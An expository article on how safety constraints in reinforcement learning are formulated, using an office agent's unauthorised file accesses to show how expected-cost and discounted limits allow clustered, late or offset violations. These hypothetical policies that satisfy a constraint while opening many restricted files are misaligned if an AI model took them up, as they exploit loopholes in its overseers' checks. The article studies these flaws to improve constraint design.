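# Expected-cost, chance, per-state and almost-sure safety constraints in reinforcement learning

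## What does it mean to put a safety constraint on a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. A score for completing the task leaves out much of what people want from the agent. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive quickly without running into anyone. Safe reinforcement learning deals with requirements like avoiding collisions, usually by imposing a constraint. The agent still pursues a high score, but only among the ways of behaving that keep some measure of harm under a fixed limit.

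The meaning of a safety constraint depends largely on which measure of harm it limits. A designer can limit the average harm per run, the chance of harm in a run, the harm in the worst runs, the harm in every run, or the harm at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations and notes that researchers had done little to work out how they relate to one another.

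### States, actions, episodes and costs

At each step, an agent doing office work on a company's computers is in some state, which includes everything that affects what can happen next, such as the current task, the open documents and the waiting messages. The agent picks an action, such as opening a file or sending a reply, which leads, partly by chance, to a new state. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. It gives each available action a probability, so the agent need not always choose the same action in a given state. In modern systems a neural network computes those probabilities, so training the agent means adjusting the network.

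An episode, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one complete run of a task from start to end. Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, the same policy can produce both safe and unsafe episodes. A claim that a policy is safe is therefore a claim about the distribution of episodes it can produce.

At each step, the agent receives a reward, r, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, c, which measures unsafe behaviour. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduces Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks in which the cost is, by default, 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as knocking a fragile vase, and 0 at all other steps. The same convention suits the office agent, with a cost of 1 for an unauthorised action, such as opening a payroll file it has no permission to read, and 0 for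 anything else. The total cost of an episode, C, is the sum of the costs at each step, and the budget, d, is the total that a constraint allows.

Many papers discount costs before summing them, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an unsafe act at step 10 counts about 0.35 times as much as one at step 0. Setting γ = 1 removes the discounting. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) sets γ = 1 for one of its safety constraints, on the grounds that in many engineering problems a future threat matters as much as a present one. The office agent's costs are also undiscounted unless otherwise stated.

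### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with a budget.

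The standard reference comes from engineering. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, small losses and high throughput, which minimises one cost while it keeps the others within set bounds. In reinforcement learning the quantity to optimise is usually a reward, and with a single cost the problem reads:

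maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] over policies π, subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, Σ is the sum over the steps of an episode, and E is the average over all the episodes that π can produce. A policy that meets the condition is feasible. Reward only determines the ranking among feasible policies, so a policy whose average cost is slightly above d is excluded however much reward it earns.

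Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 standardising safe exploration research on constrained reinforcement learning, and they called the CMDP the de facto standard for constrained problems. Papers still start from the CMDP. *SGPC* (2026) uses the discounted version, which sums costs with no fixed end, while *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps, which also fits the office agent.

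Training algorithms maximise a single number, so they need some way to handle a constraint. The most common way is to subtract the cost c, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier λ, from the reward r, so that the agent trains on r − λc. After each round, the algorithm compares the average total cost with the budget d and updates the multiplier by λ ← λ + α(average cost − d), where α sets the size of the correction and λ is never allowed to fall below zero. Suppose the office agent has a budget of 0.1 and has lately averaged 0.3 unauthorised actions per episode. With α = 0.5, λ rises by 0.1. If the average later drops to 0.02, λ falls by 0.04 and the task regains some weight. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final value of λ is informative, because a high λ means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce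 the cost.

### Why cost stays apart from reward

Since the multiplier turns cost into negative reward anyway, a designer could instead put the penalty in the reward function from the start, for example by giving an unauthorised action a reward of −5. One argument for this approach is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to which reward functions can describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

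The trouble is that nobody knows beforehand how safe a penalty of −5 will make the agent. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the benchmark, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be more profitable than careful driving. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues make the general point that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. Even a penalty that makes the agent safe by the end of training doesn't guarantee safe behaviour during training.

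In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) tested how hard it is to find a fixed penalty that enforces a constraint. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier that adjusts during training, 15 of them brought the average to the target. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer sweep might well have found a penalty that works, and a classifier is not an agent that acts over time, so the experiment is evidence about the effort of tuning and little else.

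There are also cases where no amount of tuning helps. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a problem with two states, left and right, and two rewards, which one can think of as a task reward and a safety reward. Moving from left to right earns +1 for the task and −1 for safety. Staying on the left earns nothing, and being on the right already earns +1 on both counts. Only the first step matters, and the average safety reward must not fall below 0. Say the agent starts on the left three times out of four. The post's formulas then give the following:

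| Behaviour on the left | Average task reward | Average safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | −0.5 |
| Never move | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Move one time in three | 0.5 | 0 |

Always moving breaks the limit, and the best policy that respects it moves one time in three. If we instead merge the two rewards using a fixed penalty weight, always moving scores best when the weight is below 1, and never moving scores best when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture scores the same, so even the correct weight doesn't single out the correct policy, as the constraint does. The example also shows that the best policy for a constrained problem may have to act at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process.

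Two less mathematical arguments also favor constraints over penalties. Ray and colleagues observe that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that past some level, lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A budget can be set at that level, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding further reductions. Ramirez and colleagues' argument concerns accountability. Raising a budget from 0.1 to 0.2 openly relaxes a requirement, whereas lowering a penalty from 5 to 4 can pass for routine tuning. In their example, a language model that must never produce an unsafe response ends up producing a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade-off.

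A safety constraint doesn't help if the cost function is wrong. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and that a prohibition such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks far better than instructions for assembling widgets. They present this as a conjecture, and it is a reasonable one. But the objection remains, because a limit on unauthorised actions has no effect on a harmful action that the designer forgot to forbid. Ramirez and colleagues also grant that a penalty is often better than a constraint for a mere preference with no natural threshold, though a rule against opening other people's payroll files is more than a preference.

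### What a constraint can limit

Write cₜ for the cost at step t and C for the total cost of an episode. The main options are then:

- **Expected cost.** The average total over episodes stays within the budget: E[C] ≤ d.
- **Chance.** The probability that an episode contains any violation is at most δ: P(C > 0) ≤ δ.
- **Tail risk.** The average total over the worst fraction of episodes, for example the worst 1%, stays within the budget: CVaR(C) ≤ d, where CVaR stands for conditional value at risk.
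- **Almost sure.** The total stays within the budget in every episode, apart from a set of probability zero: P(C ≤ d) = 1.
- **Per state.** The cost at each step stays under a limit ξ for that step: cₜ ≤ ξ for every t.

The usual CMDP contains only the expected-cost limit, and Ray and colleagues treat chance, tail-risk and per-state limits as extensions of it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a coarser division between cumulative constraints, which apply to an episode's total, and instantaneous constraints, which apply at each moment. Details vary between papers. For example, Chow and colleagues bound the probability that the total reaches a chosen threshold, which need not be set at the first violation.

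The expected-cost limit is popular largely because it is convenient. Wachi and colleagues note that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. Averages add, so for reward r, cost c and penalty weight λ, the expected total of r − λc is the expected total reward minus λ times the expected total cost. An algorithm can therefore penalize each unsafe act when it happens. A limit on the probability of any violation does not split into separate penalties this way, because an episode with two violations counts the same as an episode with one. The effect of an unsafe act then depends on what the agent has already done, so several methods let the policy observe a running record, such as the remaining budget.

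### Four policies for one agent

The office agent works in episodes of 1,000 steps, with one task per episode. Each unauthorised action has a cost of 1, and the budget is d = 0.1 per episode, which, read as an average, allows one violation every ten episodes. Suppose every type of task is equally common and four candidate policies do the work equally well, so they differ only in their violations.

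| Policy | Episodes with violations | Violations in each of those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | A random 10% | 1 |
| B | A random 0.1% | 100 |
| C | Every task of a fixed 10% of task types | 1 |
| D | All | 1, always at step 600 |

Under policy A, any task may go wrong, and the type of task doesn't help predict when. For example, the agent opens a restricted file while booking a meeting room, then completes the next nine bookings without opening any. Under policy B, the agent opens no restricted files in 999 out of 1,000 episodes, on average, and opens a hundred in the remaining one.

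Under Policy C, violations are predictable from the type of task. If the company has ten types and payroll queries are the one affected, the agent oversteps its permissions on every payroll query and on nothing else. Under Policy D, violations don't depend on the type of task. The agent completes 599 steps without a violation, commits one at the 600th, and then finishes the job without another.

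## What does a limit on expected total cost allow?

The office agent's episodes last 1,000 steps and its costs carry no discount, so the expected-cost limit adds up 1,000 costs and averages the total over episodes:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c₉₉₉] = E[C] ≤ d.

With d = 0.1, policies A, B and C all pass, each exactly at the limit. Policy A averages 0.1 × 1 violations per episode and policy B averages 0.001 × 100. Policy C also averages 0.1 × 1, because it always commits a violation on certain task types, which make up a tenth of its tasks. Policy D averages 1 and fails, although it can pass under discounting, which shrinks the cost of a violation as late as step 600.

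### Three averages in one number

The E in the formula denotes an average over the randomness in the policy's choice of actions and in the environment's responses. This randomness means the same task can go well one day and badly the next. In this average, policy B's 999 episodes without violations offset one episode with a hundred violations.

E also averages over starting situations. If ρ(s₀) is the probability that an episode starts in state s₀, then

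E[C] = Σ ρ(s₀) E[C | s₀].

Under policy C, the inner average E[C | s₀] is 1 for a payroll query and 0 for everything else, so the payroll office gets an agent whose expected cost is ten times the budget on every request. The overall average also depends on the mix of tasks. If payroll queries rise to 30% of tasks at the end of the month, policy C's average becomes 0.3 even though the agent behaves the same way. For a language model, the starting situation is the prompt, and the same thing happens across prompts.

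Clinical trials are a real example of this second average. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) treats a trial as a CMDP in which the agent assigns each new patient to one of two treatments. One constraint limits false positives, where the trial reports a difference between treatments that work equally well. The false-positive rate depends on how often the treatments succeed, which nobody knows beforehand, so the constraint limits its average over a range of possible success rates. A design can meet that limit and still produce too many false positives at some success rates. To limit the error in the estimated treatment effect, the paper divides the possible success rates into regions and sets a limit for each one.

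The office agent could also have a separate limit for each type of task. With a budget of 0.1 per type, policy C fails on payroll queries. Policies A and B still pass, because each limit still applies to an average over chance.

The third average is over steps. A total of 0.1 over 1,000 steps averages 0.0001 per step. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists the limit on mean cost per step as a separate form, but when every episode has the same length, it is the limit on the total divided by the number of steps. Under either limit, a hundred violations in a row count the same as a hundred scattered through the episode.

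### Why the best policy may include violations

Policies B and C can be optimal for the constrained problem, not just results of poor training. Suppose the agent can work carefully, earning a reward of 10 at no cost, or recklessly, earning 20 at a cost of 1. Always being reckless exceeds the budget of 0.1, while always being careful is feasible and earns 10. If the agent is reckless in a fraction q of episodes, its average reward is 10 + 10q and its average cost is q. Since reward increases with q, the optimal policy uses the whole budget by being reckless in one episode out of ten, which earns 11 on average.

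An optimal policy commits violations where they add the most reward. Suppose an unauthorised action adds 10 to the reward on a payroll query and 2 on each of the other nine types of task. Spreading violations evenly over 10% of all episodes gains 0.28 per episode on average. Committing one on every payroll query and none elsewhere gains 1 for the same expected total cost, so Policy C is optimal in this case.

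Policy B can likewise earn the most reward. Suppose instead that opening one restricted file is worth 10 on any task, while opening a hundred in the same episode is worth 1,500, perhaps because together they make up a complete customer database. Opening one file in 10% of episodes gains an average of 1 per episode, while opening a hundred in 0.1% of episodes gains an average of 1.5. Both use the whole budget, so the constraint gives no reason to prefer the first.

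As in the two-state, left-right problem, even the correct penalty doesn't single out the best policy. At λ = 10, careful and reckless work score the same, so training with this fixed penalty could produce a policy that is always reckless and has ten times the allowed expected cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even, but only an even mix can't be exploited. In a constrained problem, the multiplier is the opponent, and the agent needs the particular mixture against which no change in the multiplier would do better.

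### How much randomness, and when

The clinical-trials paper derives from Altman's book the result that an optimal policy need not have more random actions than there are constraints. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) counts one randomisation for a state in which the policy chooses between two actions and two for a state in which it chooses among three. If there are finitely many states and actions, the total over all states need not exceed the number of constraints. With a single budget, some optimal policy therefore chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic in the others.

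The coin toss can also come at the start. According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), a kind of problem that eventually ends and has W constraints has an optimal solution that picks one of W + 1 deterministic policies at random and then follows it throughout. The mixture of careful and reckless policies is the case W = 1. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a similar result for long-run averages and shows that constraints with room to spare at the optimum don't add to the number of policies needed.

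The two kinds of coin toss can have the same average cost and produce very different episodes. Suppose that in every episode the agent comes across a restricted file 100 times, and that opening it doesn't affect what happens next. One policy opens the file with probability 0.001 each time. Another makes a single random choice at the start of each episode and, with probability 0.001, opens the file all 100 times. Both average 0.1 violations per episode. The first policy has at least one violation in about 9.5% of episodes, while the second has 100 violations in 0.1% of episodes and none in the rest.

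These two policies are equivalent in a CMDP. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that expected reward and expected cost depend only on a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. (They use discounted frequencies, but the same holds for undiscounted totals over a fixed number of steps.) Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and expected cost, even if they spread violations differently across episodes.

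*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that random behaviour is hard to defend in applications like autonomous driving, where people want to know why the system acted as it did. Requiring a deterministic policy avoids this problem, but the best deterministic policy may earn much less reward. Even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. When random policies are allowed and the environment is fully known, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely.

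If the agent picks between policies by a coin flip at the start, a plan that was optimal when the agent made it can be far over budget once the coin has come up "reckless", because the expected cost for the rest of that episode is then 1. In ordinary decision problems, the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that breaks this principle, and that limits on each individual run do not have this drawback. An expected-cost limit therefore bounds the policy's expected cost before an episode begins, but guarantees very little about an episode already under way.

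### What the limit guarantees

An average does rule some things out, as long as costs are never negative. If an episode's total cost is at least k with probability p, those episodes alone contribute at least kp to the average. So kp ≤ E[C] ≤ d, which gives Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ d/k.

For the office agent, at most 10% of episodes can contain any violation, at most 1% can contain ten or more, and at most 0.1% can contain a hundred or more. Policy A exactly reaches the first bound and policy B exactly reaches the last, so tightening these bounds requires knowing more about the policy.

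A limit on expected total cost gives a crude way to limit the probability of any violation. Wachi and colleagues describe how Ono and colleagues used it in 2015. The chance of entering an unsafe state is never more than the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so keeping the expected number below δ also keeps the chance below δ. However, this method rejects some acceptable policies. For example, a policy that has a 5% chance of entering unsafe states in an episode, and makes 20 visits to them when it does, averages one visit per episode. A limit of 0.1 excludes this policy even if a 10% chance of entering an unsafe state would be acceptable.

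The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget d grows. Once d reaches 1, Markov's inequality no longer limits the share of episodes that contain a violation. An office agent with a budget of 20 could open 20 restricted files in every episode and still satisfy the constraint.

If costs are non-negative and the budget d is zero, the expected-cost limit allows exactly the same policies as the almost-sure limit, because no episode can have a negative total to offset a positive one. To prove this, suppose E[C] ≤ 0. Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ 1/n) = 0 for every positive whole number n. The event C > 0 is the countable union of these events, so it also has probability zero. Conversely, if C ≤ 0 with probability one, then E[C] ≤ 0.

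The equivalence fails when costs can be negative, because negative costs in some episodes can offset positive costs in others. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state problem that shows this, if we count a safety reward of −1 as a cost of 1 and a safety reward of +1 as a cost of −1. Suppose half of the episodes start in the left state and half in the right. An agent that always moves right from the left state has a cost of 1 in episodes that start on the left and −1 in episodes that start on the right, where it has no choice to make. Its average cost is zero, so it satisfies a zero budget on expected cost while exceeding that budget in half of all episodes.

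Credits can also cancel violations within an episode. If the office agent received a cost of −1 for each phishing email it reported, it could open one payroll file per report and finish every episode with a total of zero. Even an almost-sure limit on the total would allow this. Wachi and colleagues restrict costs to the range from 0 to 1 and note that their theoretical results require nonnegative costs.

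A practical drawback of enforcing a zero budget with a multiplier is that the multiplier can never decrease, because the average cost can never be below zero.

### Why most algorithms use it

Expected cost has the form of a value function, the standard tool for predicting how much reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards. The cost version is

V_c(s) = E[cₜ + cₜ₊₁ + … | sₜ = s],

and it obeys the same step-by-step rule: the expected cost from here on is the expected cost of this step plus the expected cost from the next state. Many reinforcement learning systems already train a network, called a critic, to predict future reward. A second critic trained in the same way can predict future cost.

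Policy-gradient methods use those predictions to adjust the policy. They make an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the policy's average in that state, and less likely if it leads to less. To handle a constraint, the algorithm replaces this difference in reward, A_r, with A_r − λA_c, where A_c is the matching difference in cost. Lagrangian PPO does this with proximal policy optimisation, a popular method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update.

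Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost limit d directly in each policy update. It estimates how a small change to the policy would affect expected reward and expected cost, then looks for the change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within d. These estimates are accurate only near the current policy, so CPO also restricts the size of the change.

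Wachi and colleagues' table of representative work lists 22 papers under the expected-cost formulation, including those behind CPO and Lagrangian PPO, and two under the almost-sure limit on an episode's total cost. However, the table lists no theoretical guarantee of safety for either CPO or Lagrangian PPO, during training or after it. One obstacle is that the problem is no longer a linear program once the policy is a network with adjustable parameters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which extends policy gradients to constrained problems, notes that the problem is in general non-convex in those parameters, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal.

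An algorithm also has to estimate the average cost from recent episodes. A batch of 20 episodes has about a 2% chance of including one of policy B's bad episodes. Nearly every batch would therefore contain no violations, and a Lagrangian algorithm would respond by lowering the penalty for violations.

### When an average is the right limit

For some harms, a hundred violations in one episode do exactly as much damage as one violation in each of a hundred episodes. Someone who runs the agent many times then has little reason to care how the violations cluster. Over 10,000 episodes, policies A and B both average 1,000 violations, so their expected damage is the same, although B's total is less predictable, with a standard deviation of about 316 compared with about 30 for A.

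The classic applications of CMDPs fit this description. Altman's examples are delays, losses and throughput. A network operator can reasonably accept a slow hour if the service is fast the rest of the time. A stricter limit would reduce performance to prevent events that each do little harm.

A limit on expected total cost suits the office agent less well. Opening a hundred restricted files in one session may expose a whole database, which is probably much worse than a hundred unrelated slips. The designer could assign a higher cost to the hundredth file than to the first, but the state would then have to include how many files the agent has already opened.

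A limit on average use is also wrong for a resource that can run out, because use must stay within the limit every time. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below what the battery holds until it reaches a charger. If half the trips need 60% of the battery and the other half need 120%, the average is 90%, so the car meets the limit on average but runs out of charge on half the trips.

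Sometimes one quantity needs two kinds of limit. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) consider a transmitter that sends data with as little delay as possible. Higher power makes each transmission more likely to succeed, so without a constraint the transmitter would always use the maximum. They limit the average power and the peak power. An average limit suits energy use because energy use adds up over time. The peak limit applies to each transmission separately, however little power the others used.

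## What does discounting do to violations late in an episode?

Policy D, which commits one violation at step 600 of every episode, has an expected total cost of ten times the budget when every step counts equally. Many algorithms, however, enforce the discounted limit

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

with γ below 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the problem this way, with a single γ for reward and cost. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) calls 0.99 the usual default, and at that value policy D passes.

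### Why costs carry a discount

Discounting lets us compare policies on tasks that never end. Without it, an agent that commits a violation every thousand steps and one that commits a violation every ten steps both have an infinite total cost. If the cost per step is at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explains that discounting also makes learning more stable. A critic can learn by repeatedly replacing its estimate for each state with the cost of the current step plus γ times the estimate for the next state. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 1 in any state, they differ by at most γ after one update. This property, called contraction, guarantees that the estimates converge to the same answer from any starting point.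 Without the discount, the update is not a contraction, and the basic algorithm may not converge.

Another advantage of discounting is lower variance. If each of 1,000 steps has the same small, independent chance of a violation, a discount of 0.99 cuts the variance of the total about twentyfold. This reduces the noise while keeping almost all of an action's effect on the next few steps, but it also removes most of any effect that comes 500 steps later.

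### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Suppose a task has no discount but stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The agent reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the expected total cost is Σ γᵗE[cₜ], which is the discounted cost. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2021) describes the discount factor as a model of this random lifetime. With γ = 0.99, the average lifetime is 100 steps.

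Some real tasks end like this. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, mention equipment whose lifetime follows a geometric distribution, so old equipment is no more likely to fail at the next step than new equipment. Dewanto and Gallagher give other examples, including someone shutting down a robot and bad weather causing an engine failure. They warn that the model may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or the agent's actions, as it would for a robot that breaks when it hits a wall. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a random cut-off to interpret the discounted value of reaching a safe set of states.

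The office agent's tasks always last 1,000 steps, but a discount of 0.99 weights violations as if only about one task in 400 reached step 600 and one in 23,000 reached step 1,000. Policy D's violation therefore adds little to the discounted sum because it happens so late.

### What a discount of 0.99 lets through

The weights fall quickly at γ = 0.99 and much more slowly at 0.999:

| Step | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
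|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 230 | 0.099 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.61 |
| 600 | 0.0024 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, a policy that is certain to commit one violation satisfies the constraint if the violation comes at step 230 or later. A policy that commits a violation at every step from step T onwards has a discounted cost of at most 0.99ᵀ/(1 − 0.99) = 100 × 0.99ᵀ, which falls below 0.1 once T reaches 688. The office agent could therefore take 312 unauthorised actions in a row and still satisfy the constraint, although their undiscounted cost is 3,120 times the budget.

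Policy D has a discounted cost of 0.0024, about a fortieth of the budget, so it passes easily.

Policy D still passes if the budget is reduced to account for discounting. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts the budget for long tasks by dividing the permitted rate of violations per step by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a rate of 0.1 per step becomes a discounted budget of 10, and the office agent's permitted rate of 0.0001 becomes a budget of 0.01. Policy D meets this budget because the conversion assumes that violations are spread evenly over time, and policy D's are not. The smaller budget also rejects some policies that the original limit allowed. For example, a policy that commits one violation at step 0 in 5% of episodes averages half the permitted number of violations, but its discounted cost is 0.05, five times the new budget.

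Discounting also complicates limiting the probability of a violation by constraining expected cost. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) proves that this approach works if γ is high enough and the horizon is short enough.

### Why a limit on every episode has the same problem

Policy D's discounted cost is 0.0024 in every episode, so no good episodes are offsetting bad ones. The problem is the weight on each step. The almost-sure limit that Wachi and colleagues describe applies to every episode but keeps the discount:

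P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1.

Policy D also satisfies this limit. Policy B, which opens a hundred files in 0.1% of episodes, satisfies it too if it opens them in consecutive steps and never starts before step 642.

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) train agents under a limit on each episode's discounted cost, with a separate discount factor for safety, so any unused budget grows over time. They want safety with probability one partly because landing a plane safely 99% of the time may not be good enough. But a landing comes at the end of a flight, where a discounted limit is weakest. If the safety discount factor were 0.99 and a crash had a cost of 1, a crash at step 600 would count for only 0.0024 against the budget.

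### What training adds to the problem

If the budget is 0.1 and the algorithm settles on policy D, it has solved the problem it was given. A Lagrangian algorithm would measure an average cost of 0.0024 and, because this is below the budget, keep lowering the penalty λ until it reached zero.

With a budget of zero, discounting doesn't change which policies pass. Every weight γᵗ is positive, so with non-negative costs the discounted total is zero only if every cost is zero. Policy D fails, but training may take a long time to correct it. Suppose opening the file at step 600 adds 10 to the reward at that step, so the agent has a reason to stop only once λ exceeds 10. With the step size of 0.5 used earlier, an undiscounted cost of 1 raises λ by 0.5 per round, so λ reaches 10 after 20 rounds. With a discounted cost of 0.0024, it takes more than 8,000 rounds. A larger step size would help, but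 it would also raise λ too much after early violations.

Discounting also weakens the signal for earlier actions that lead to a violation. If the agent requests administrator rights at step 100 and misuses them at step 600, the cost counts as only 0.0066 when the critic evaluates the request, which is less than an error of 0.01 in the critic's estimate.

The few experiments on this question are small. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, and note that discounted risk can't exceed this true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. They trained an agent in a six-by-six grid where 21% of moves went in the wrong direction. The agent earned a reward for reaching a goal and had to keep its risk below 0.13 where possible. Training with discounted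 and undiscounted risk produced the same policy. But in both cases they used the undiscounted risk to decide how much weight the reward could have, so the experiment tested the discount only as a training signal. Every square was also within five moves of an error state.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares discount factors of γ = 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, with ten runs each, on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The discount factor had no significant effect on reward or on the number of safety violations during training. This is weak evidence about late violations, because a bad push in CartPole topples the pole fairly soon. To settle the question, an experiment would need a task where violations can occur hundreds of steps after the actions that cause them.

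### Counting late violations in full

The simplest fix is to drop the discount and add up the costs over a fixed number of steps, as in the original limit for the office agent. This requires a known end point, and the best policy generally depends on how many steps remain. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds. The policy therefore needs the time step as an input, along with the state.

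Discounting reward but not cost creates another difficulty, because late violations keep their full cost while the rewards they bring shrink. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the best policy may then change over time, and that an algorithm searching for a fixed policy may oscillate. On endless tasks, there may be no best policy. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent must eventually reach a target but incurs a discounted cost to get there. Postponing the move always lowers the cost, but never moving violates the requirement, so every acceptable policy can be slightly improved. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead applies the same discount to all signals and gives the policy an undiscounted running total of the cost as input.

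For tasks without an end, a designer can limit the long-run average cost per step:

lim (1/N) E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1}] ≤ permitted rate, as N grows without bound.

A long-run average counts late steps as much as early ones. If the office agent starts a new task as soon as it finishes the last, policy D averages 0.001 violations per step, ten times the permitted rate of 0.0001. But if the agent stops permanently after one task, every policy has a long-run average of zero, as Dewanto and Gallagher note for rewards in tasks that end. An agent that deletes a customer database once and never commits another violation also averages zero, because a finite number of violations, however serious, does not change the long-run average.

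Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, nevertheless argue that long-run averages suit safety better, because discounted costs favour policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the argument. The ACPO algorithm adapts CPO to average costs. In a task where a simulated point robot gathers objects, ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than CPO with γ = 0.999, without more constraint violation. With a four-legged robot, the gain was 41.1%. These results don't isolate the effect of the discount, because ACPO also differs from CPO in how it estimates advantages and recovers from violations. ACPO also exceeded its limit more in the two tasks with the largest state spaces.

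ACPO's theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. Wachi and colleagues observe that this kind of assumption often fails in practice, because an agent may be unable to recover from a catastrophic action.

A designer who wants to keep the discount can move it closer to 1 for costs. At 0.999, policy D's discounted cost is 0.55, so it fails the constraint. Any cost discount above about 0.9962 would exclude it. At 0.999, a single certain violation would pass only from step 2,302 onwards, long after the office agent has finished. But an agent that works for 10,000 steps could still commit a certain violation after that point and pass, so the discount has to rise with the length of the task.

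Raising the discount factor γ makes learning harder. In the worst case, halving the error in a critic's estimates takes 69 updates at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. CPO's guarantee also weakens, because its error term contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which rises from 99 to 999.

Raising only the cost discount factor makes cost weigh more heavily relative to reward as the episode goes on. With 0.99 for reward and 0.999 for cost, a violation at step 600 weighs about 228 times as much, relative to reward at the same step, as a violation at step 0. The agent then has a reason to take more risks early than late, even in the same state. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, if some policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal one that stops changing after some step. Before that step, the policy may need to know the time as well as the state.

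## What do chance and tail-risk constraints add?

Removing the discount reveals the problem with policy D, but an expected-cost limit still treats policies A and B the same, because both average 0.1 violations per episode. Policy A commits one violation in 10% of episodes, while policy B commits a hundred in 0.1% of them. A chance constraint limits how often episodes go wrong, and a tail-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes, so the two can rank the safety of policies differently.

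### Risk per step and risk per episode

A per-step chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at any given step to some level p:

P(cₜ > 0) ≤ p for every t.

A joint chance constraint covers the whole episode: P(C > 0) ≤ δ.

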